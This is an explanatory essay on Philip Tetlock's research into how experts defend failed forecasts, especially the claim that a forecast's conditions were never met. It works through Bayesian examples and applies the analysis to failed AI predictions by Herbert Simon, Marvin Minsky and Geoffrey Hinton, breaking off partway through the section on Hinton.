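# "The conditions were never met": Tetlock's belief-system defense for failed forecasts, and its use in AI prediction

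## What Tetlock's experts said when their forecasts failed, 1988 to 1999

A belief-system defense is an argument that keeps a failed forecast from counting against the theory behind it. The term comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and asked them years later what they made of the results. One defense he recorded is the claim that a forecast was never properly tested, because the conditions it assumed did not hold.

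In 1988 some of the Soviet specialists in Tetlock's sample predicted that the Communist Party would grow more authoritarian over the next five years. The Party lost power in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of that year. When Tetlock interviewed the specialists again, those who had been wrong tended to agree that background conditions had changed since they made the forecast. By this account, they had read the country correctly at the time.

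The excuse depends on the form of the prediction. A conditional forecast has the form "if X holds, Y will happen", and the "if" part is called the antecedent. In the forecast that the economy will grow if a government privatizes state industry quickly, the antecedent is quick privatization. The forecaster also makes many unstated assumptions, for instance that the government will not wreck the currency in the meantime. These are the background conditions, which economists and philosophers cover with the phrase "ceteris paribus", or "other things equal". If growth never comes, the forecaster can reply that the government did not really privatize, or that it did and then ruined the result with reckless monetary policy. Both replies are called the unmet-conditions defense.

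Both replies are logically valid. The forecast follows from the theory, the antecedent and the background conditions together, so its failure shows only that at least one of them was false. But Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that outside the laboratory "ceteris paribus is never satisfied", so a forecaster can always say truthfully that other things did not stay equal. This saves the theory only if the change could have reversed the outcome.

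### The experts and their forecasts

In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) traced his study of expert forecasts to the years of Mikhail Gorbachev's rise, when he watched political advisers explain away their mistakes. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Events contradicted both camps, but neither concluded that its theory was wrong. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", an older phrase for a situation in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens. He decided to measure how accurate experts were, and over roughly two decades he gathered about 28,000 forecasts from 284 of them.

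The 1988 questions looked up to five years ahead and included whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that experts often had trouble beating simple actuarial models, or even chance. Experts did better on some slow-moving matters. In *Long-Range Subjective Probability* (2024), Tetlock's group scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 over 5, 10 and 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders.

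Across the project, experts' accuracy varied with their style of reasoning, but not with their political leaning or optimism. Tetlock called the two styles hedgehog and fox, names he took from the Greek poet Archilochus by way of the essayist Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs reason from one big idea, extend it to many subjects and speak with great confidence. Foxes combine many ideas, distrust grand theories and adjust their views as events unfold. Foxes forecast more accurately, although Tetlock credited hedgehogs with some of the boldest correct predictions, including the civil war in Yugoslavia and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

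In his papers of the late 1990s, Tetlock used a related measure called need for closure, the preference for quick, firm answers over open questions. People who score high on it tend to accept the first adequate explanation and keep it despite contrary evidence. Tetlock combined it with a measure of how much people prefer simple explanations. He expected high scorers to see the past as inevitable, forecast confidently, and defend their forecasts when those forecasts failed.

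### The 1998 follow-up interviews

Tetlock published the first of these papers, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, in 1998. In the first of its two studies, which was about the past, he presented experts with "what if" claims that threatened theories many of them held. One was neorealist balancing, the theory that states join forces against any state that grows too strong, which implies that Hitler was more or less bound to lose. Tetlock challenged it with the claim that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing British airbases and radar stations. An expert could deny that Göring might have done so, deny that it would have won the battle, or accept both points and deny that it would have changed the eventual outcome. Committed experts used all three replies more than uncommitted ones did. They used the last most often and the first, which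 disputes whether the condition could have held, least often.

The experts argued about conditions much more readily when the failed claim was their own forecast. For Study 2, Tetlock collected five-year forecasts from 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada. The failed forecasts included predictions that the Soviet Communist Party would tighten its rule and predictions, made in 1988 and 1989, that white minority rule in South Africa would continue or become more oppressive. The Canada forecasts were about whether the country would hold together. After the five years, Tetlock interviewed the specialists again and asked them to rate statements on 9-point scales, including one that the background conditions of the forecast had changed.

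| Country | Specialists | Agreement that conditions had changed: inaccurate forecasters | Agreement that conditions had changed: accurate forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 38 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| South Africa | 26 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Canada | 29 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

The gap is more than three points in every country, and the two groups fall on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. They hardly differed in how confident they said they were in their grasp of the underlying forces at work. Inaccurate forecasters averaged 6.5 on that question and accurate ones 6.8. Country averages ranged from 6.3 to 7.1 for inaccurate forecasters and from 6.5 to 7.6 for accurate ones.

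Some of the gap in the table could reflect honest answers rather than bias, because each forecast has its own background conditions. An expert who predicted a harsher Party relied on the security services staying loyal and the leadership staying united, while an expert who predicted reform may have relied on neither. Bias could still explain part of the gap, since both groups of Soviet specialists had watched the same country over the same five years, and it cannot have changed a great deal for one group and very little for the other.

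The low ratings from accurate forecasters deserve as much suspicion as the high ratings from the rest. If the forces at work in 1988 really did change, then a specialist who reasoned from them to the right answer was lucky, and the correct forecast gave little support to the theory behind it. Hardly anyone has a motive to raise this point about a success. An expert who looks for changed conditions only after a failure will count every correct forecast as support for the theory and no failed forecast as evidence against it, even if every excuse is accurate.

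### The other excuses

Tetlock also recorded three defenses that do not depend on conditions. One of them, the close-call counterfactual, is the claim that the predicted event almost happened. Specialists who had forecast a harsher Soviet regime argued that the coup of August 1991, in which hardliners briefly seized power, had nearly succeeded. Those who had expected white rule to last in South Africa tended to believe that it could easily have lasted without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Anyone who had predicted the break-up of Canada could cite the Quebec referendum of 1995, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

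Experts who say they were almost right are sometimes correct, and a few events can decide how good an expert looks. In *Long-Range Subjective Probability*, Tetlock's group examined how the specialists' advantage would change if particular events had gone differently. The advantage would have grown if Iran had got the bomb before 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war before then.

Experts who use the off-on-timing defense claim that the predicted event is late but will still happen. They might say, for example, that hardline communists may yet return to power in Moscow. In the remaining defense, the expert stops claiming that the event will happen and argues that politics is so hard to predict that one wrong forecast should not discredit the framework that produced it.

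Some of these excuses are hard to combine. Suppose a specialist claims both that the forces of 1988 had stopped governing Soviet politics and that the hardliners almost won in 1991. If the hardliners were that strong, much of what the forecast relied on was still in place, which counts against the claim that conditions had changed. The specialist can reconcile the two claims by saying which condition failed and when, but not by simply agreeing with both.

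### How Tetlock put the question

When Tetlock collected the forecasts, he told the experts to assume that "those same underlying forces continue to be influential". Many of them later said that this condition had failed. It helps the experts that the condition was part of the question from the start, because critics often complain that forecasters discover such conditions only after a forecast fails. In the terms defined above, Tetlock had turned a background condition into an antecedent.

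The antecedent was very loose, though, because the instruction did not list the forces or set a level of influence below which a force would no longer count. Two people could disagree over whether the forces of 1988 were still influential in the Soviet Union of 1990, with no agreed way to settle it. The instruction also makes the confidence ratings less absurd than they look. An expert can understand the forces at work in 1988 and still be surprised by what replaced them, so the expert can report both a sound grasp of the forces and a change in conditions without contradiction. But the expert cannot easily claim to have understood the country well enough for a five-year forecast, because that requires some view of which forces will last, and the forecast had failed on this point.

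In the paper, Tetlock distinguishes a false antecedent, such as a named policy that was never tried, from changed background conditions, though later summaries often merge the two. An outsider can usually check the record to see whether a government carried out a named policy, but a forecaster can add to the list of background conditions after the fact. As worded, the ratings of around 7 concern background conditions, so they don't measure how often experts say that a named policy was never tried.

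In Study 2, Tetlock found that experts with a high need for closure were more inclined to use the three other defenses, but he reported no such link for the claim that background conditions had changed. The study therefore does not support the idea that closed-minded experts are more likely to blame the conditions.

There are a few possible reasons why no link appeared between rigid thinking and this defense. The instruction had given every expert the same condition, so using it as a defense may not have required unusual stubbornness. The defense was also partly true. The Soviet Union, at least, had changed fundamentally, and open-minded experts could see that as well as anyone. Or the samples may have been too small, since only the inaccurate forecasters had something to defend. They were a subset of 38, 26 and 29 people, so the studies could easily have missed a modest link. The result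 is weak evidence that no link exists, but it is still a good reason not to treat the defense as a sign of rigid thinking.

### What the 1999 paper added

A year later Tetlock published a broader account, which also appeared in 2002 as a chapter in a collection on human judgment. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), he drew on more studies than in his 1998 work, which covered three countries. He also asked whether the defenses preserve an expert's confidence and whether they are rational.

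The list of defenses was also longer, with five entries. One, now listed separately, was that the forecast's conditions were never met (a false antecedent). For example, an expert might insist that real shock therapy, an abrupt switch to free markets, would have prevented hyperinflation if anyone had practised it. Another was that the conditions were met but something unexpected broke the usual link between cause and effect. The other three were that the predicted outcome almost happened, that it would still happen later, and that politics is unpredictable. Tetlock extended the list again in his 2005 book.

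Mistaken experts who relied heavily on defenses stayed about as confident in their views as before. Those who had been just as wrong but made little use of defenses became less confident. This comparison among mistaken experts was missing from the 1998 ratings, which compared people who had been right with people who had been wrong.

Tetlock also found that the more confident an expert had been, the more defenses the expert used after a forecast failed. Some of this is what an unbiased reasoner would do, though wounded pride may also play a part. Suppose an expert thinks a theory is 90% likely to be right and that, independently, the necessary conditions are 70% likely to hold. For simplicity, suppose the predicted event happens if the theory is right and the conditions hold, and not otherwise. If the event doesn't happen, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability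 in the light of evidence, the chance that the conditions failed rises from 30% to 81%, and the chance that the theory is right falls from 90% to 73%. A colleague who started at 60% confidence in the theory should end at 31%, and should put the chance of failed conditions at only 52%. The more confident expert therefore has better grounds for blaming the conditions and should lose less confidence in the theory.

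But neither of them should keep their initial probability. In this example, the expert can stay at 90% only if they learn from another source that the conditions failed, because the failed forecast alone does not establish this. So experts who defended their forecasts strongly and did not change their probabilities were reasoning well if they had independent evidence about the conditions. They were reasoning badly if they inferred from the failed forecast that a condition had failed and then treated that as established.

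The interviews cannot distinguish between these people, because the experts supplied the ratings themselves after they knew the outcome. Across the studies, Tetlock found overconfidence and a tendency to cling to prior beliefs, both of which were greater among experts with a strong preference for simplicity and closure. But he warned against dismissing all the excuses as "transparently defensive post hocery". Any of them could be the correct explanation of a particular failure.

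## The 2005 book: the full list of defenses, and when this one is sound

An expert whose forecast fails should usually lose some confidence in the theory behind it, but people with different politics find it hard to agree on how much. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew together two decades of experts' forecasts, Tetlock had the experts settle the amount themselves before they knew the outcome. In the opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he asks good judges both to "get it right" and to "think the right way", which includes updating their beliefs when evidence comes in. He measured this updating with what he called reputational bets.

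### Reputational bets

In a reputational bet, an expert states in advance how likely an outcome is if their own view is right, and how likely it is if a rival view is right. These two probabilities, together with the expert's initial confidence in their own view, determine how confident the expert should be in it once the outcome is known.

Suppose a specialist is 80% sure of their reading of Soviet politics. They give the Communist Party a 90% chance of keeping power if that reading is right and a 40% chance if the rival reading is right. The Party then loses power, which had a 10% chance on the specialist's reading and a 60% chance on the rival reading. The likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability on the first reading divided by its probability on the second, is 1 to 6. Bayes' rule multiplies the specialist's starting odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio, giving 4 to 6, so their confidence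 should fall from 80% to 40%.

Few experts moved that far. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Steve LeCompte reports how much of the required change each of the two groups made.

| Result of the forecast | Hedgehogs: share of required change made | Foxes: share of required change made |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19% | 59% |
| Right | 80% | 60% |

In the Soviet example, a fox who made 59% of the required change would end at about 56% confidence, and a hedgehog who made 19% of it would end at about 72%. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also gives 59% and 19% for mistaken experts, and adds that in some exercises hedgehogs changed their confidence in the wrong direction.

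Foxes moved too little, but by almost the same share of the correct amount whether they had been right or wrong. The hedgehogs' uneven response leads to larger errors over time. Suppose an expert starts out 50% confident in their view and makes two predictions. Each predicted event has a 70% chance of happening if the expert's view is right and a 30% chance if the rival view is right. The first prediction comes true and the second fails. The two results cancel, so the expert should end at 50%. A hedgehog who moves by the shares in the table ends at 62%, and a fox ends within half a point of 50%. After enough forecasts like these, a hedgehog can become very confident even though the record favors neither view.

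Collins also reports that unless Tetlock asked them to consider the rival view, experts nearly always calculated the odds as if their own reading of the world were correct. The Soviet specialist above should give the Party an 80% chance of keeping power, but an expert who ignores the one-in-five chance that the rival reading is right will say 90%.

### The seven defenses

Experts who had lost a bet could still argue that they owed little or nothing. The book lists seven ways of doing so. The first five are those of the 1999 paper, and the last two are new:

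1. *Challenging whether the conditions for hypothesis testing were fulfilled*: the "if" part of the forecast never came true, so events did not test the theory.
2. *The exogenous-shock defense*: the conditions held, but an unlikely event from outside upset the result.
3. *The close-call counterfactual defense*: the predicted event almost happened.
4. *The just-off-on-timing defense*: the predicted event is late and will still happen.
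5. *The "politics is hopelessly cloudlike" defense*: politics is too unpredictable for a single miss to count against anyone.
6. *The "I made the right mistake" defense*: the forecast was wrong, but it erred on the safer side.
7. *The low-probability outcome just happened to happen*: the odds were sensible and the expert was unlucky.

While Tetlock was writing, supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq were explaining why nobody had found weapons of mass destruction, and he heard several of these defenses from them. Some said the weapons would still turn up. Others admitted they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but thought this more prudent than underestimating it. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs relied on the defenses more than foxes did after making serious mistakes.

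### What the unmet-conditions defense claims

The first item on the list is the plainest form of the unmet-conditions defense. It often concerns a policy that its supporters say was never properly carried out, like the shock therapy in the 1999 paper. Tetlock's book also gives an older example, the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, which was meant to knock the Ottoman Empire out of the war and nearly ended Winston Churchill's career. Churchill combined the unmet-conditions defense with the close-call defense when he insisted that the plan had almost worked and would have succeeded if commanders had carried it out more resolutely.

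Forecasters can also prepare the excuse in advance, perhaps without intending to. Some supporters of the Iraq war predicted great long-term benefits "if we just stay the course". The phrase doesn't specify how many years or troops that would take, so if the benefits never arrive, any withdrawal will look like a failure to stay the course.

The journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe the general problem in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, an essay for Cato Unbound. To score a forecast that policy x will lead to outcome y, a judge must decide whether the government adopted x exactly as the forecaster intended. Governments usually adopt only something close to x, so if something unlike y follows, the forecaster has what Gardner and Tetlock call "a lot of wiggle room".

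The exogenous-shock defense is easy to confuse with this one. Suppose an expert predicts that a government will win re-election if the economy grows. If the economy shrinks and the government loses, the expert can say that the condition was not met. If the economy grows but an assassin kills the prime minister and the party loses, the expert has to admit that the condition was met and blame the assassination. The two defenses are harder to tell apart when the forecast rests on an "other things equal" clause, because an assassination breaks that clause too. Even then, nobody disputes when an assassination happened or that it did, whereas people can argue for decades about whether a government's reforms were real.

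With either excuse, the expert usually also claims that the predicted event would have happened otherwise. Researchers can check Russia's actual policies to see whether it ever had real shock therapy, but the claim that real shock therapy would have worked is about a history that never took place. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that liberals and conservatives agree that Ronald Reagan could easily have died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have outlived the 1980s without him as president. In Tetlock's data from the early 1990s, answers to that question tracked ideology so closely that he could have used it as an item on an ideology scale. He added that people who make claims about what would have happened feel that they are stating facts.

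A careful expert can say that the conditions were not met and claim nothing more. If that is true, the forecast was a poor test of the theory, and the expert may keep roughly the confidence they had before. Adding that the theory would have been proved right if the conditions had been met only repeats the theory, so it gives nobody a new reason to believe it.

### The case for the defense

The defense is logically valid. The forecast "if X holds, Y will happen" has not failed when X is false, just as a doctor's prediction that a medicine will work has not failed when the patient never took it.

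Scientists rely on the same reasoning. *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019) explains that the philosopher Karl Popper separated science from pseudoscience by asking whether a field's theories were testable and falsifiable. But the French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis alone, because every experiment also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of their others. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, accepted in 1970 that scientists protect their central theories by changing these other assumptions. He thought this was legitimate as long as the changes led to new predictions that came true.

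Astronomy has an example of each result. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's laws implied it should be. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the position he had calculated. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. Both defenses of Newton's laws had the same form, and astronomers had to look for the planets to find out which one was sound.

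People who study politics also have another reason to want conditions in their forecasts. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* argues that a good theory's answer will depend on circumstances rather than be a plain yes or no. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on similar grounds. He argued that nobody does well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, and that hedgehogs are at their best on conditional ones, such as how a large stimulus would affect GDP.

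Another economist, Robin Hanson, replied in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) that researchers can test conditional forecasts by scoring only those whose conditions come true. If the conditions come true for one forecast in five, a study needs five times as many forecasts to be equally informative. Hanson found it "a bit suspicious" that Cochrane showed no interest in helping to design such a study.

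Gardner and Tetlock agreed that Cochrane's idea deserved a test, though they doubted it would succeed. One reason for their doubt was that they knew of virtually no evidence that experts are better or worse at predicting changes of policy or regime, the usual conditions in political forecasts, than at predicting outcomes. This bears directly on the unmet-conditions defense, because it implies that an expert who was wrong about the conditions has made the same sort of error as one who was wrong about the outcome.

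### Excuses for failures only

Tetlock accepted that any of the defenses could be correct, but he was suspicious because experts used them so selectively. The only direct evidence about the conditions defense is the 1998 ratings, in which accurate forecasters tended to deny that conditions had changed. Experts also blamed bad luck for their failures far more often than they credited good luck for their successes, according to a line from *Expert Political Judgment* quoted in SoBrief's summary. According to Collins, experts often said they had nearly been right, but almost none made the same allowance for other people who had predicted something that did not happen.

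Tetlock also tried adjusting the scores to allow for some of the hedgehogs' objections. LeCompte reports that partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but closed it only when the credit was implausibly large. Allowing for disputes over whether a forecast had come true did not help hedgehogs catch up either, because foxes raised such disputes about as often.

### A worked example

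A numerical example shows how much the defense is worth. Suppose an expert's theory has one rival, and the two are equally likely at first. The expert has predicted an event, Y. The conditions for the forecast have a 90% chance of holding, whichever theory is true. If they hold, Y has a 90% chance under the expert's theory and 30% under the rival's. If they fail, Y has a 20% chance under either theory.

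On the expert's theory, the overall chance of Y is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. On the rival theory, it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 29%. An expert who ignores the rival theory, as most of Tetlock's experts did, will forecast 83%.

Y does not happen. This had a 17% chance on the expert's theory and a 71% chance on the rival's, so belief in the expert's theory should fall to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.71), or about 19%. That is the right answer while nobody knows whether the conditions held. If someone finds out, the answer changes:

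| What people know about the conditions | Chance of no Y: expert's theory | Chance of no Y: rival theory | Belief in the expert's theory, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They held | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Nobody knows | 17% | 71% | 19.3% |
| They failed | 80% | 80% | 50% |

An expert who can show that the conditions failed keeps all of their original confidence. Merely suggesting it helps little, because their confidence should then be 19.3% instead of 12.5%. The absence of Y raises the probability that the conditions failed only from 10% to 18%. Even someone who was completely certain of the expert's theory should put that probability at only 47%.

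Good excuses also can't explain why a large group of experts hardly changes its mind. In the example, 18% of the experts whose forecasts failed will find that their conditions weren't met, and they can stay at 50%. The other 82% should drop to 12.5%. The average is 19.3%, the same as if nobody had checked the conditions. So if Tetlock's hedgehogs allowed properly for failed conditions in their bets, honest excuses should not have cut their average change to 19% of what the bets required. But they may not have allowed for them. Many of the experts were also forecasting the same few countries, so one failed condition could have excused many of them.

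The defense also leaves the expert with a mistake to account for, because it only moves the error from the theory to the conditions. The 83% forecast for Y missed, and if that was because the conditions failed, the expert's 90% forecast for the conditions missed too. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which gives 0.69 for Y and 0.81 for the conditions.

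One such miss proves little, since conditions with a 90% chance of holding should fail one time in ten. But suppose the expert makes ten separate forecasts like this one and later says the conditions failed in five of them. If 90% was the right figure, the chance of five or more failures is less than 1 in 500. Either some of the excuses are false or the expert was badly overconfident about the conditions.

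Overconfidence would not be surprising, since Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the book that events experts are 90% confident of happen about 70% of the time. If the conditions in the example had only a 70% chance of holding, Y's failure to occur would reduce belief in the theory to 30% instead of 19%. But the expert should then have forecast Y at 69%, not 83%. More doubt about the conditions makes a failed forecast count less against the theory, but it also means the expert should have been less confident in the forecast.

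The example also assumes that the conditions are equally likely to hold under both theories, which is often untrue. A specialist who thought the Soviet system was stable would have expected its leaders to stay united, while one who thought it was rotting might not. Suppose the conditions have a 90% chance of holding under the expert's theory but only 60% under the rival theory. Proof that they failed then reduces belief in the expert's theory from 50% to 20%, because the failure was more likely under the rival theory.

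### Three tests

The arithmetic suggests three questions to ask of anyone who says that the conditions were never met.

**Did the forecaster state the condition beforehand?** Every forecast depends on many background conditions. If there are ten, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 65%. A forecaster who can choose the condition afterwards can therefore point to a failed one about two times in three, however good or bad the theory is. The condition should be in writing, because Tetlock found that experts misremember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. It should also be precise enough for a critic to tell when it has failed, and "stay the course" is too vague for that.

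**Is there evidence that the condition failed, apart from the missed outcome?** In the example, only independent evidence takes the expert from 19.3% back to 50%. An economist who says that a country never tried real shock therapy can point to price controls or subsidies that stayed in place. If the only evidence is the hyperinflation, the economist is using the failed forecast to prove the excuse. Churchill's defenders do have independent evidence, since the navy broke off its main attack on the straits in March 1915 after mines sank three battleships. This shows that the commanders stopped, but not that they would have won by going on. Such evidence needs as much scrutiny as any other, and LeCompte reports that experts of all kinds were less critical of data that suited them.

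A forecaster who fails one of these two tests may still be right about the conditions. But without independent evidence, the forecaster is in the "nobody knows" row of the table and should lose most of the confidence that the forecast put at stake. Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and judge the theory as if the conditions had certainly held.

**Does the forecaster lower their confidence in anything?** A forecaster who shows that the conditions failed can keep believing in the theory and become less sure of knowing when its conditions will hold. That should change their next forecast. An economist who has watched five governments abandon shock therapy halfway can still believe that it works when a government completes it, but should tell the sixth finance minister that the government will probably abandon it too.

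## Predictions of what AI would do, and the conditions blamed when they failed, 1958 to 2026

Tetlock questioned the same experts before and after their forecasts came due, so he could compare excuses across a whole sample. The nearest equivalent for AI is a study of predicted dates, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used 257 predictions, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Just over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed, and their time horizons were spread in much the same way.

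Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result rested on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who was an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters into four groups. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence chose dates 10 to 25 years away 54% of the time, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

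Armstrong and Sotala's study can show that people often place human-level AI about two decades away, but not how they explain failed forecasts. Nobody asked the fifteen people whose forecasts had failed, and reducing a forecast to a year removes any conditions attached to it. Armstrong and Sotala left explicitly conditional forecasts for later papers. The evidence on excuses therefore comes from individual cases, mostly famous ones. Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus were chosen because they appealed to a condition, so their cases do not show how common the defense is.

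### Simon and Newell's chess champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped found AI research in the 1950s. In November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which the two published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The speech contained four ten-year forecasts, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The most famous was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

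Simon went through all four with the journalist Doug Stewart in 1994, in an exchange published as Stewart (1994), *Omni Interview*.

| Forecast for 1967 | Simon's account in 1994 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Wrong "by a factor of four" |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Came true |
| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Came true |
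| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Came true, apart from a possible quibble about "most" |

Computers fell short because they played too weakly, not because the rules kept them out. In 1967 a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT entered ordinary tournaments in Massachusetts and played like an amateur, while Tigran Petrosian held the world title. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

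Simon did not blame the rules either. His "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess, and there wasn't". This is an unmet-conditions defense, but the condition is not the one he had put in the forecast. The closest remark in the speech is that the forecasts rested on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". A listener could infer that research had to keep up its pace, but hardly that work on chess had to increase enormously.

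Alan Turing had attached a much better condition to a forecast in 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits could pass for human with 30% of questioners after five minutes of conversation. Ordinary home computers had that much memory by 2000, so nobody could blame a lack of memory when no program passed for human at that rate.

Some independent evidence supports Simon's excuse. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo attacking the philosopher who had ridiculed the chess forecast, Papert (1968) remarked that the best checkers program had received more dedicated work than any equally gifted programmer had given to chess. He thought the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Papert was on Simon's side, but he was explaining why checkers programs were stronger,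 not why the chess forecast had missed its deadline.

So the effort probably was small, but it is much less clear that more effort would have produced a champion by 1967, and Simon himself gave a reason to doubt it. After his death, a magazine assembled an imaginary dinner conversation from his earlier statements, and Vox (2003) reposted it in *Article*. Asked about the thirty-year delay, Simon answers that there was "no way to do it" with machines as slow as those of the time. If that is right, too little effort doesn't excuse the failed forecast, because no amount of programming would have been enough. If computer speed doubled every two years, it increased about 32,000-fold between 1967 and 1997.

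Simon could answer that better methods would have made up for slow machines. In his theory, grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, so a program that knew which moves to examine would not need to examine millions. But Hans Berliner, a chess master who wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon with Simon on the committee, thought there had been no real hope of a program that played in the human style until neural networks could learn, according to his recollections in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading conventional program while examining far fewer positions. That gives some support to Simon's view of chess, but AlphaZero had learned to play on thousands of specialized chips.

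Deep Blue's victory is weaker support. The event Simon predicted happened thirty years late, and largely through brute force rather than the selective search his theory favored. Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls that Simon was pleased to see his forecast vindicated but disappointed by the method.

In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for a reference for the chess forecast. In their emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. But by his own account he had badly misjudged how much work other researchers would put into chess, which should have made him less sure of any forecast that depended on their choices.

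Berliner recalled that Simon also used to justify such predictions to him by saying they were good for science because they motivated the field to pursue important goals. That may be true, but when a forecast is meant to attract effort, it is hard to excuse its failure by saying the effort never came.

Simon also judged generously the forecasts he counted as successes. In the 1957 speech he said that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music and that a competent judge found it aesthetically interesting. In 1994 he cited music from the same project as proof that his forecast about computer music had come true, because several professional musicians had told him they found it aesthetically interesting. By that standard, the forecast was practically true when he made it. Pamela McCorduck, a friend who interviewed him for her history of AI, writes in *Herbert Simon*, part of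 *This Could Be Important*, that he explained the four forecasts "not entirely convincingly".

### Minsky and the missing HAL

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, is often quoted as telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He denied saying it, and Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, found enough errors in the article to take the denial seriously. Minsky's own writing is more reliable evidence. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

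A generation later, in 2001, Minsky gave a talk on why no machine like HAL existed. HAL is the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Minsky had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film. He said the field had worked on the wrong problems. Researchers had crowded into neural networks and other fashionable methods, he argued, while only a handful of people in the world studied how a machine could represent everyday knowledge in several ways and reason with it. He thought a machine like HAL could have existed by then if more researchers had worked on that problem.

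Minsky had not made the 1967 forecast conditional on what researchers would choose to study. He had independent evidence that the work was neglected, since anyone could compare attendance at conferences on the two subjects, but his defense also depends on the claim that the neglected work would have succeeded. One large project, Cyc, tried something close to that work. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with, and his team worked on it for decades without producing anything like HAL. A single project cannot show whether Minsky's claim was right, particularly as he wanted several kinds of representation at once.

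The later history of AI counts against him more heavily. The first programs that could converse about almost anything were large neural networks, which came from the line of research he blamed for the delay. His preferred research might have produced such programs sooner, but his explanation of 2001 wrongly implied that neural networks were a distraction from the goal.

Minsky became less confident about dates. American Heritage (2001) quotes him in 1982 calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. In an interview published in 1997, he recalled agreeing around 1970 with his colleague John McCarthy's remark that hard work would bring an intelligent system in "from four to four hundred years". The earliest endorsement of the remark that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. Because the range extended to four hundred years, no one alive at the time could have seen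 the forecast fail, so Minsky would never have had to excuse it.

McCarthy believed that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, whereas Simon and Minsky both assumed in their excuses that more work of the right kind would have been enough. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which more money and labor can speed up, from progress that depends on new insights. More work may be enough to build a faster chess machine, but that is much harder to establish for common sense, when nobody knew which ideas were missing.

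### Radiologists and robotaxis

Some forecasters don't cite unmet conditions when their predictions fail. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

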